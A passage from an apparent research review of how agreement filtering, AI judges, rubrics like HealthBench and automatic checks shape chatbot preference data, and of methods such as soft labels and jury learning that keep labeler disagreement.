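A model can also end up weaker on a value because of who labeled its data, even if nobody filters for agreement. Ali and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. These effects are smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every toxicity rating and using the majority vote, but the equal numbers make them easier to interpret.

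These results are partly what one would expect from the ratings. Conservative and Black participants were more likely to call a given reply emotionally aware, so a model trained on their ratings could satisfy them with replies that other people found cold. It's less clear that the resulting models were worse. GPT-4o-mini scored them, and its scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those White and liberal participants would give, so a Black user might not have found the replies lacking in it.

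Agreement within each group was also fairly low. For toxicity, Krippendorff's α ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Hiring raters from a single group would therefore change the model without removing most of the disagreement. In a real dataset, an agreement filter could also change each group's share of the remaining ratings. Researchers would have to check for this before attributing the filter's effects to the loss of contested values.

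### Why so few examples are about justice

The five researchers in Obi and colleagues' study reached high agreement after discussing their codebook. They then labeled 6,501 items from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset by the main value in each. The table gives example requests from each category.

| Value | Share of items | Example of a user's request |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | Where to get a flu vaccination |
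| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Which branch of the military is largest |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Help with robbing a dentist |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | A comparison of Latinos to animals |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | How to feel more comfortable around people |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | How to lose ten pounds quickly |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | How to buy a slave |

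Legibility bias could explain why two-thirds of the data is about information and only 3% is about justice, but so could the questions users asked, which largely determine the category. People ask chatbots for facts more often than they ask about slavery, so justice would be rare even in a dataset whose labelers agreed about everything.

Disagreement between labelers also seems unlikely to explain why justice is rare in Anthropic's data, since Anthropic did not filter its labelers by agreement. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to two other datasets, where justice was even rarer. It made up 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons, a set of questions and answers from OpenAI, and 0.17% of a set of instructions with replies written by GPT-4. No human labelers chose between replies in the GPT-4 set, so disagreement between labelers can't have removed anything from it.

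Within HH-RLHF, the classifier found justice in 1.76% of the preferred replies and 1.76% of the rejected ones. These equal rates are weak evidence that labelers neither favoured nor avoided justice, because the test could hardly have detected a preference. The two items in each pair share the same conversation and differ only in the final reply. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each item, or roughly 100 words, so in longer conversations its input would often have been the same for both.

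Although 1.76% is a small share, HH-RLHF is so big that it amounts to about 3,000 pairs, more than Gooding and Mansoor used to train each reward model. Whether 3,000 pairs are enough depends on how varied they are and whether their labels are good. Obi and colleagues found some bad labels, and adding more like them would not help a model learn about justice. In one item, the user asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the labeler preferred a reply that suggested redefining what a woman is.

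Obi and colleagues also found that the classifier recognised justice, the rarest value, most easily. Its F1 score was 0.88 for justice, 0.65 for well-being and 0.63 for empathy. They attribute the low scores to a lack of examples, but justice had about half as many examples as either of the other two. A better explanation may be that requests about slavery or animal cruelty contain distinctive words, while a need for empathy often has to be inferred from the whole message. This fits the idea that diffuse values are harder to learn, at least for a small classifier.

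To test for legibility bias, researchers would have to compare a dataset before and after filtering. If 6% of the original pairs concerned justice but only 3% of the surviving ones did, the filter would have removed a disproportionate number of pairs about justice. If the share was 3% both times, the builders would need to look instead at which requests they collected.

### What developers and researchers choose to measure

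Companies may collect few examples about care or justice simply because they want to sell something else. A company whose customers use chatbots for programming, for example, has an obvious reason to pay for comparisons of code. Smart and colleagues cite a critic who argues that financial incentives often turn alignment research into product development. That argument is about motives, and none of the studies here measures how commercial priorities affect datasets.

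A review of 94 alignment papers gives better evidence about research practice. Most of the papers did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Only 3% described values "thickly", as part of the lives of the people who hold them, and 91% did not refer to any specific group whose values the model should follow. If researchers ask only which reply is better, disagreement about kindness may never show up in the data for a filter to remove.

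The way Smart and colleagues chose papers probably exaggerates the reliance on preferences. They started with four well-known papers and looked for others that cited them, favouring the most cited. At least three of the four are about learning from human preferences or feedback, so papers citing them are likely to use preferences too. The review covers work up to 2024, and its figures describe papers, not the models that companies released.

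The review also shows what researchers lose if they insist on agreement. Its raters agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 53% on whether its description of values was thick or thin. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values at all, with a κ of only 0.22, so the finding that 79% of papers did not is approximate. If Smart and colleagues had kept only the questions with agreement above 80%, they would have lost their headline finding, along with the questions about whether values are static and whether there is more than one basic value. They kept these questions and published the agreement figures, noting that some subjectivity was to be expected.

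### Learning the style instead of the value

A model can learn the wrong lesson from preference data even when every labeler agrees. If the kinder reply in most pairs is also the longer one, the model may learn to write longer replies.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer values or surface features from people's choices. They showed a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by the same user. For example, the user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that is fair. The model then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. If it predicted the informal assistant, it had followed the value rather than the style.

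The nine models followed the value in 30% of more than 100,000 predictions, and each did so less than half the time. Giving them more examples made no difference. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the share to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The models were versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Llama 3, all of which newer models have since replaced.

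Following the style wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples fit both explanations equally well and some people choose an assistant for its tone. Ashkinaze and colleagues checked that people could recognise the values in the options, and that people thought it reasonable to predict a choice from a known value. But they don't report how often people would infer the value from the examples alone, so we don't know whether 30% is worse than human performance.

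The researchers put the examples in the prompt, did no training, and did not vary agreement, so the benchmark is only indirect evidence about preference data. But it suggests how an agreement filter could do harm. Suppose three of five labelers choose the kinder reply and the other two choose the longer one. When the kinder reply is also longer, all five agree, but when it is shorter, they split three to two, and a filter that requires four votes removes the pair. The kinder reply is then the longer one in every remaining pair, so a model trained on those pairs can't learn from them which quality people wanted. If it followed length as often as the benchmark's models followed style, it would choose the longer reply over the kinder one 70% of the time.

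In this case, filtering for agreement would make the model less kind, even if many examples about kindness remained. But the filter could break such a link if most labelers disliked long replies, so its effect depends on what labelers disagree about.

### Training one value and moving others

Training a model on one value might also push another aside. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, measured how the values that models express change together. They asked four models to rate their agreement with various actions in everyday situations, and converted the answers into scores for ten of Schwartz's values. Then they steered the models towards security, or away from power, stimulation or hedonism, and asked again. They steered the models mostly by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt, but also trained one small model, Qwen3-4B.

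They calculated how much each value's score had changed in each situation, then how strongly the changes in different values correlated. They call the overall strength of these correlations the "value alignment tax". Two models can make similar progress on the intended value but have different taxes. When the models were given two examples, DeepSeek-V3.2's score for security rose by 0.08 and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.07, but their taxes were 0.11 and 0.15 respectively.

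The correlations behind these figures seem to be very weak. The tax is the square root of the sum of the squared correlations, divided by the square root of the number of values. With ten values, and leaving out each value's correlation with itself, a tax of 0.15 corresponds to a typical correlation of only 0.05. (Including those correlations would make the tax at least 1.) The trained model's figures were similar, from 0.10 to 0.16. Some pairs of values may have been more closely linked, and conformity, tradition and security often changed along with others. But on average, you could infer almost nothing about how one value changed in a situation from how another did.

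The word "tax" is also misleading here, because the measure counts any shared movement between values, whether good or bad, as Chen and Shen acknowledge. If training a model to be honest also made it kinder, the tax could go up. The study shows why developers should check more than the value they are training, but it doesn't show that values people agree about displace the ones they dispute. Chen and Shen did not vary how much people agreed about the values, and they measured only the judgments that models gave, not how the models treated users.

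### The missing experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have filtered preference data by agreement and then measured a range of contested values in the resulting chatbot, though one may have gone unnoticed. Ali and colleagues came closest, but they measured only toxicity in that test and used different amounts of data.

A better version could start with 10,000 pairs of replies, each judged by five people. The researchers would record which values were at stake in each pair before looking at agreement, so they could see what the filter removed. They would also repeat some pairs to find out which labelers contradicted themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving less weight to items on which labelers disagree with each other or contradict themselves. The experiment should treat the two cases separately, because it is testing the practice of giving less weight to everything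 people dispute.

If the filter kept 6,000 pairs, the researchers would train copies of the same model on the following data:

| Training data | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 pairs | How the chatbot behaves without a filter |
| The 6,000 pairs with high agreement | The overall effect of the filter |
| 6,000 random pairs | How much of that effect comes from having less data |
| 6,000 high-agreement pairs, with each value as common as before filtering | Whether the filter does harm by making some values rarer |
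| All pairs, without answers from labelers who contradict themselves | Whether removing careless answers is enough |

(The fourth set needs some spare high-agreement pairs about the values that the filter thins out, so the researchers might have to collect more of these.)

Every set should keep the individual answers. If the researchers used majority votes in only some sets, they could not tell whether a difference came from losing pairs or from making the remaining labels look unanimous. They should also train several copies of the model on each set, because Gooding and Mansoor's results differed so much between two similar sets.

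The researchers would then test the chatbots on new conversations, including some in which accuracy conflicts with care or fairness. People from groups with different views, none of whom had labeled the training data, would compare the replies separately for each value. An AI judge could help but not replace them, since it may have learned from similarly filtered data. If people preferred the filtered chatbot's replies 45% of the time instead of 50%, the researchers would need roughly 800 comparisons per value for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

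If legibility bias is at work, the chatbot trained on high-agreement pairs should do worse on care and fairness than the one trained on 6,000 random pairs, but as well or better on accuracy. If it did equally well on everything, the filter would be harmless, at least for that dataset. If it did worse on accuracy too, the problem would more likely be a general lack of difficult examples. If restoring the original share of each value removed the difference, builders could keep their filters and collect more pairs about care and fairness.

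A first attempt would not require new preference labels, because the MultiPref dataset already includes four people's judgments of each pair of responses. Someone would still have to sort the pairs by value, and there may be too few about care or fairness to train on.

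## Do AI judges, written rubrics and automatic checks avoid the problem?

Developers no longer rely only on people's comparisons of replies to train and test chatbots. They also use language models to judge replies, graders to check replies against written criteria, and programs to check whether answers are right. Some developers, including Anthropic, also train on written principles. None of these methods requires labelers to agree on which reply is kinder, but developers can still rely on agreement earlier, when they decide which judge to trust, which criteria to keep or which tasks to use.

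### How developers choose an AI judge

An LLM judge is a language model that rates or compares replies in place of a person. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers usually test one. Several people rate each item, the developers combine the ratings into a single "gold" label, and they score the judge on whether it matches that label. If three of five labelers find reply A kinder, the gold label is A, and a judge that agrees with the other two counts as wrong.

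People who think an item has two reasonable answers still have to pick one, and they may not pick the same way a model does. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge they selected with the usual test, which allows only one answer per item, performed 34% worse than the one they selected by allowing for several reasonable answers.

Some researchers report separately how well a judge does when human annotators agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disagree with them. Its judge matched two human annotators in 84–96% of the cases where both agreed, except on a question with four possible answers, where it matched them in only 44.9%. This is a sensible test of whether a judge understands the task, but it leaves out the cases where the annotators disagreed.

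### Judges on disputed items

AI judges match people less often on disputed items, but that isn't necessarily a failure, because people also match each other less often on those items. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3 Sonnet decide whether one sentence follows from another, a question that five people had also answered. The model matched the majority on 89% of items when all five people agreed, 78% when four did, and 61% when fewer did. When only three of five people give the majority answer, each person matches it 60% of the time on average, so the model did about as well as one of the five on the most disputed items. It did worse than the people on the items where all five agreed, missing 11% of them.

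This didn't show in the overall agreement score. Krippendorff's α was 0.72 between the model and the human majority and 0.70 among the people, so the model looked as good as a person.

Newer models show a similar drop. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares how people and 13 language models sorted texts from 14 political science studies into two categories each. For each text, it sets aside one of three human answers and checks whether the other two agree. In the seven studies with the most agreement, the models matched the third answer about 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they didn't. With only two categories, the third answer always creates a two-to-one majority when the other two differ, so the models sided with that majority 66% of the time.

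The drop can also be small. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each turn of a conversation. An AI judge giving yes-or-no ratings scored 0.80 for matching the most common rating when three or four people had chosen it, and 0.755 when only two had.

Nakamura and colleagues argue that ambiguous texts and instructions cause much of the disagreement among both people and models. When they rewrote the instructions for one study, agreement among the three people (α) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also moved closer to them. As with any codebook, some of that gain may come from following the same convention rather than sharing a judgment.

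A builder can use this pattern, because disagreement between models helps locate disputed items with little effort. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), when two AI judges disagreed about an answer, people also disagreed about it 27% of the time, 8.4 times the rate for other answers. People agreed on most of the flagged answers, so someone would still have to review them. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) similarly found that models were less certain about questions on which human annotators disagreed.

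It is worrying when all the models lean the same way on a question that divides people. *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) compared how physicians and models ranked health services for two patients. The models agreed with the physicians on 94% of services when the physicians had a strong consensus, but on only 21% when the consensus was moderate. For services with moderate consensus, physicians gave high priority to help with diet, exercise or weight in 38% of ratings, and models did so in 9%. The study measured the models' own priorities rather than their judgments of replies, but a judge with the same leaning would always mark down a view that many physicians hold. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that AI judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, and so may hide disagreement on contested questions such as what counts as hate speech.

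### Consistent judges that are easy to sway

Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three cheap models built for judging text, which return a choice or a score with probabilities instead of writing text. Each dataset had 1,500 items, divided in advance into a clear half, on which people agreed more, and a disputed half, on which they disagreed more. The researchers swapped the order and the labels of two texts and measured how much the model's probability of preferring one of them changed. The table gives the average change in percentage points, with clear items first and disputed items second.

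| Texts compared | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes and sayings | 7.3 / 7.8 | 8.3 / 8.8 | 6.1 / 6.9 |
| Chatbot replies | 6.5 / 7.8 | 6.4 / 6.8 | 5.0 / 6.3 |
| Summaries | 4.2 / 9.4 | 6.4 / 11.4 | 4.1 / 6.8 |

For summaries, irrelevant changes shifted the models' judgments roughly twice as much on pairs where people disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. For jokes and replies, the difference was small. The table shows how easily the judgments shift, not how accurate they are. If disputed pairs are closer calls, we should expect some extra shifting on them.

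On the full set of items, Perplexity Decider almost always gave the same answer when asked the same question again (almost perfect test–retest reliability). But when the researchers reversed an invented claim about which of two jokes most readers had preferred, it changed its choice in 40% of pairs, so its judgments depended on something other than the jokes. When asked which of two replies was more helpful and which was less helpful, Clef Flash chose the same reply for both in 68% of pairs.

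HelpSteer2 has a combined preference of zero, meaning a tie, for 53 of the pairs of replies. When the researchers added "no preference" as a last option, none of the three models chose it for any of these pairs. A judge like this would pick a winner even when people were divided over which reply was kinder, much as majority voting does.

### Which people should a judge agree with?

An AI judge's measured accuracy also depends on whose ratings it is compared with. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated for four qualities. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' average ratings but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'.

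The crowdworkers agreed with each other quite well, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the cause. The reliability of the average rating was about 0.8 for both crowdworkers and experts. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did. As the judge model increased through six sizes, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06. Agrawal and Mamidi found nearly the same gap for relevance with three newer models.

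Narayanan does not identify the cause. The experts had seen each other's scores before a second round of rating, and the crowdworkers had not. The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article being summarised but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they may have been partly rating the article. Both groups would pass a reliability check, and a developer who used only one would have no sign that the other group's ratings differed. If hospice nurses and software testers disagreed about what makes a reply kind, an AI judge could look excellent or useless depending on which group the developer hired.

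AI judges do have an advantage once somebody has decided on the standard. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in chatbots, six people and an AI judge decided whether replies broke a written rule. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (κ = 0.71), about as well as the people agreed with each other. A developer could therefore write a careful standard for kindness and have a judge apply it to a million replies, which would be far too expensive with people. But averaging more verdicts from the same judge won't remove its bias.

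### HealthBench

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good reply, each worth some number of points. The best-known example is HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria a reply meets. Criteria can be worth between −10 and +10 points, so a reply can lose points for doing something it shouldn't.

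OpenAI also made a smaller version, HealthBench Consensus, that keeps only criteria on which the physicians strongly agreed. This filters out disagreement by removing criteria instead of replies. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 34 of these criteria and analyse 60,896 physician judgments of whether a particular reply met one of them.

The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, even though nearly every case had only two judges. They said a criterion was met 77% of the time, and two people who each said so at random at that rate would agree in about 65% of cases. Agreement of 77.5% therefore corresponds to a κ, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.36. (HealthBench puts agreement between physicians at 55–75%, apparently on a measure that gives more weight to the rarer answer.) Here too, physicians who agreed on a principle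 often disagreed on how to apply it. They strongly agreed on criteria about referring emergencies, but disagreed in about 26% of cases over whether a reply met them.

Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the criteria that survived the filter, and a majority of the models called 70% of them normative, meaning that they concern what a reply ought to be like. This counts against the simplest version of legibility bias, in which only dry facts would survive. However, the three models agreed only moderately on which criteria were normative. The surviving criteria also cover matters such as asking for missing information and expressing uncertainty, which can be normative without having much to do with care or dignity.

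Physicians also disagreed more often when a prompt was ambiguous or lacked information. They split in 28% of those cases, compared with 13.4% when the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Adding the missing details to a prompt could therefore settle some disagreements that a filter would discard, though this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Rubrics as rewards

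Developers can also train on rubrics. In *RubricsTree* (2026), a model writes replies to health questions, a grader marks each relevant criterion as met or unmet, and the weighted total becomes the reward. The researchers used HealthBench Consensus because they considered its criteria "deterministic, unambiguous, and agreed upon across raters". But physicians' judgments of actual replies don't support that description.

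Rubrics remove one cause of legibility bias. In Bradley–Terry training, a value's weight depends on how many people choose the reply that shows it. With a rubric, somebody sets the weight directly and can give kindness 10 points even if labelers often disagree about it.

Unreliable grading still reduces that weight, but in a predictable way. Suppose kindness is worth 10 points and the grader is wrong 30% of the time in both directions. A kind reply then earns 7 points on average and an unkind one earns 3, so the difference is 4 instead of 10. The developer could restore the 10-point difference by raising the criterion to 25 points. This works only if the errors are random. If the grader systematically mistakes short condolences for coldness, more points will make the problem worse.

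To make grading more reliable, developers can split kindness into items that are easy to check. For the grieving user, the rubric might give 5 points for the right deadline, 3 for mentioning the death and 2 for offering further help. A reply that puts the deadline between "Sorry for your loss" and "Can I help with anything else?" gets all 10 points. A reply that gives the deadline and mentions the death in the user's own tone, but leaves out the offer because it would sound like a call centre, gets 8. Training on this rubric would teach the chatbot to add the offer every time.

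The fault is similar to the one critics found in the DSM-III criteria for antisocial personality. Each item is a reasonable sign of kindness, but adding up the items ignores how they fit together, which is largely what a diffuse value consists of. More items can help, and so can criteria that require judgment, such as whether the reply suits the user's tone, though these make grading less consistent. A developer could test how much is lost by splitting kindness into items by training one chatbot on the separate items and another on a single question about kindness, then asking new people which one treats users more kindly.

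Outsiders can at least read a rubric and object to it. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench because its physicians chose and weighted the criteria without explaining why one matters more than another. *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model to help check all 1,135 criteria in a related test, HealthBench Professional, against published medical guidelines. The guidelines supported 881 criteria, contradicted 28 and had no information on 67. For another 9, they acknowledged a lack of evidence or consensus. The remaining 150 covered non-medical matters such as formatting and asking for context.

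Nobody could audit 1,135 preference labels this way, because a label like "A is better" doesn't include a reason. With a rubric, a patient or a nurse can point out that a criterion for dignity is missing. But an auditor can't use a medical guideline to confirm that a reply is kind, so the criteria most closely related to care are also the hardest to defend in this kind of audit.

### Automatic checks

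In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the judge. It runs tests on a model's code or compares an answer with a key, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Agreement still affects which tasks are chosen, because only questions with a settled answer can have a key. The check gives the same result every time, but code can pass the tests and still contain a fault they don't cover.

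A program could check that a reply gives the correct deadline for registering a death, but it would give the same reward whether or not the reply also offered condolences. Kindness would therefore not raise the reward, and would lower it only if it competed with accuracy, for example under a length limit.

Developers use rewards from automatic checks to teach mathematics and programming, so it would be odd to criticise these rewards for not testing manners. The criticism is stronger if checkable tasks crowd out the rest of training, or if a developer picks the final version of a chatbot mainly by its scores on them. In either case, the developer needs another way to measure how the chatbot treats people.

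Such training might also affect how well a model understands disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict what share of people would give a particular answer, using five datasets on hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. It compared DeepSeek-R1 and related reasoning models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models, in five sizes from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

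For each dataset, they selected 200 items on which between a third and a half of people had disagreed with the majority. On these, the reasoning models came closer to the true share than their counterparts in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items, the reasoning models came closer in 62% of comparisons but were better in only 40% at telling which items divided people.

Reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the cause, because prompting the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions on the divisive items in 70% of comparisons. Ni and colleagues also read a sample of the explanations. In 85% of cases, the reasoning models' explanations relied on the assumption that everyone would apply the labeling guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' explanations took into account that people's backgrounds differ. The team suspects that training on mathematics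 and code, where there is one right answer, encourages this assumption.

The 18% makes the difference look larger than it was. When the team gave no examples, the reasoning models' predictions for divisive pairs of chatbot replies were off by 24 percentage points on average. The ordinary models were off by 27 points when they answered at once and by 20 when they thought first. All of them did poorly, since a model that always answered "half" would have been off by at most 17 points on these items. The reasoning models other than R1 had learned by imitating R1's outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about checkable rewards. A model that misjudges how many people would find a reply unhelpful may also still write a kind one.

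## Can a model learn from disagreement instead of discarding it?

A model can learn how people divide over an item and, with enough data on each labeler, who is likely to take which side. Researchers developed most of the methods on short texts and images, and some have since been adapted for reward models. None of these methods determines what a chatbot should do when people disagree.

The idea behind these methods, that disagreement can be informative, is older than today's chatbots. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked crowdworkers which medical relation a sentence expressed. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that calls antibiotics the first treatment for typhus. Workers disagreed about a sentence describing people using DDT on typhus-carrying insects when antibiotics were scarce. A careful reader can infer from it that antibiotics treat typhus, but a quick reader may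 see no relation. The disagreement shows how unclear the sentence is, and a majority vote discards that information.

Aroyo and Welty also warn that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels. One project told labelers to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from Washington counted as placing her there. But Aroyo and Welty also claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which their results don't support. Whether antibiotics cure typhus isn't a matter of opinion, even if readers disagree about what a sentence on the disease means.

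Plank (2022) introduced the term "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, choosing "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views can't all be right. Some methods resolve the variation by voting or filtering, and others use it. Plank found that most papers proposing methods that use the variation still tested them against a single correct label.

Xu and colleagues apply the idea to preference data. They describe a shift from treating variation as noise to treating it as a useful signal, and then as a *Selbstzweck*, German for an end in itself. The last two views need different support. If variation is a useful signal, models that learn from it should do better at something, which researchers can test. If it is an end in itself, builders should keep it even when no score improves, and the argument is about whose views deserve to be included.

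### Soft labels

The simplest method is to train on the whole distribution of answers, known as a soft label, instead of only the majority answer. Suppose three of five labelers prefer reply A, and a model predicts that a person would choose A with probability *q*. The training loss is the cross-entropy already given for reward models, −*t* ln *q* − (1 − *t*) ln(1 − *q*), where the target *t* is 1 with a majority label and 0.6 with a soft label.

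| Predicted probability of A | Loss, majority label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

The majority label always rewards more confidence. The soft label rewards a prediction of 0.6 and heavily penalises near-certainty.

Training a reward model on soft labels, meaning the share of labelers who preferred each response, is the same as Bradley–Terry training on every labeler's answer. Soft labels therefore keep the model from scoring a narrow win like a unanimous one, but responses that differ on a contested value still get only slightly different scores.

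Label smoothing makes every target slightly less certain without requiring extra answers. Kohli (2026) compared it with soft labels in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli measured how well each model's uncertainty matched the division among people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Soft labels reached 0.64, while majority labels and every strength of smoothing scored between 0.45 and 0.49. Smoothing treats all items alike, so a model can't learn from it which items divide people. The models were about equally good at picking the majority answer, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen almost no benefit from soft labels.

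Kohli then used fewer labelers per item and repeated the test on 990 chatbot conversations that people had rated as safe or unsafe. The table shows how much of the full improvement over majority labels remained with each number of labelers.

| Labelers per item | Sentences: matching the distribution | Sentences: finding divisive items | Safety: matching the distribution | Safety: finding divisive items |
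|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 85% | 62% | 93% | 69% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |

Three to five labelers per item, the number most datasets have, are enough to bring a model much closer to the human distribution. Finding the divisive items takes more, because it takes fewer answers to identify the most popular choice than to estimate the size of the minority. These figures are somewhat optimistic for a builder on a small budget, because in the sentence test Kohli reduced only the training labels and still used all 100 answers per item to decide when to stop training.

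A model can learn from a distribution of answers with an ordinary loss. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) trained on one person's answer at a time and changed the answer on each pass through the data. If *q* is the model's predicted probability of A, each vote for A gives a gradient of *q* − 1 on A's logit, and each vote for B gives *q*. With three votes for A and two for B, the average is 0.6(*q* − 1) + 0.4*q* = *q* − 0.6, which is the same gradient as training on a soft label of 0.6 for A.

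On a set of small photographs with five answers each, this method gave slightly better predictions than soft labels (a loss of 0.56 against 0.59, averaged over five runs). With all the available answers, both methods had a loss of about 0.51, well below the 0.73 for majority labels. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large comparison from 2025 in which soft labels, and training on each person's judgment as a separate example, both did better than more complex methods.

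This may not carry over to preference data. When Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each labeler's answer separately, the models still couldn't identify the pairs that strongly divided people. Each preference pair has few answers, and the pairs vary far more than photographs of cats and lorries, so there may be too little repetition for a model to learn which kinds of reply are divisive.

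### A separate output for each labeler

A soft label records how many people chose each reply, but not who they were. Suppose five labelers judge 100 pairs like the one about the grieving user, and two of the five favour the brief reply each time. The soft labels are the same whether those are always the same two people, which suggests a settled difference in taste, or different people each time, which looks more like uncertainty.

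Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, preserve the difference by giving each labeler a separate output. One shared network turns a text *x* into a list of numbers *h*(*x*), and a small final layer for labeler *j* turns that list into a prediction of *j*'s answer. The loss adds up the errors for the people who actually labeled the text:

loss = Σ*ⱼ* −ln *qⱼ*(*j*'s answer)

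They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 people had labeled as hate speech or not, with about three people per post. The majority vote of the 18 outputs matched the labelers' majority better than a model trained on majority labels did, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. One explanation is that majority labels can be inconsistent, since two posts with the same slur may get opposite labels only because different people read them. Training took 22 minutes, compared with 20 for the majority-label model. Training a separate model for each labeler took 158 minutes and produced worse results.

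The model with separate outputs had a higher F1 score and raised fewer false alarms, but it found only 60% of the posts that the majority considered hateful, compared with 69% for the ordinary model. Which model is better depends on whether a missed hateful post or a wrongly flagged post does more harm.

Separate outputs also give a simple measure of how divisive a text is: the number of predicted "yes" votes times the number of predicted "no" votes, divided by the square of the total. A three-to-two split gives 6/25, or 0.24, and a unanimous vote gives 0. On the Gab posts, the average score was 0.05 when the model classified a post correctly and 0.17 when it didn't, so a platform could send high-scoring posts to a human moderator.

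The method needs many answers from each person. On GoEmotions labels, it beat the ordinary model for only two of six emotions, and some of the 82 labelers had no positive examples of an emotion. With only the 53 most prolific labelers, it did better on four of the six, but the margins could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing the jury

When a model can predict how individual labelers would answer, the person deploying it can choose whose answers count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) let that person specify a jury of twelve, for instance six women and six men, or people from the group that a comment insults. The model draws many juries that fit the description from its pool of labelers, predicts each juror's answer, and reports the median jury's verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

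Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 online comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Most people had rated only about 20 comments, so their model also uses ratings from similar labelers to predict each person's. Its predictions for individuals were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary model. A version given only people's groups, such as race, gender and politics, was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from information about individuals. Some of that gain probably came from learning how each person uses the scale, since people who share a view of toxicity may still rate comments differently.

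The ordinary model was also less accurate for some groups than for others. It was off by 1.12 for Black labelers and 0.83 for Asian labelers, while the jury model was off by 0.65 and 0.62.

In another test, online moderators designed juries for a fictional platform. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people among the original labelers, and the verdicts differed from an ordinary model's on 14% of comments. The 14% difference doesn't isolate the effect of the moderators' choices, because the jury model also predicts people's judgments better. A fairer comparison would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with the original mix of labelers.

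A jury shows whose views count, and it gives whoever picks the jurors a lot of power. Suppose 80% of recently bereaved people prefer the brief reply, while 70% of everyone else prefers the longer condolence. With two bereaved jurors out of twelve, the condolence gets an average of 7.4 votes. With eight, it gets 4.4 and loses. The model also predicts each juror's vote from answers that real people gave to other questions, so those people never see the case itself.

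### What one score does with two groups

A standard reward model has no jury and simply ranks replies by the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues identified, the average probability that a reply wins against each of the others. Take three replies to the grieving user, and suppose the labelers form two groups:

| | Long condolence | One line, then the deadline | Deadline only |
|---|---|---|---|
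| Ranking by 60% of labelers | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ranking by 40% of labelers | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
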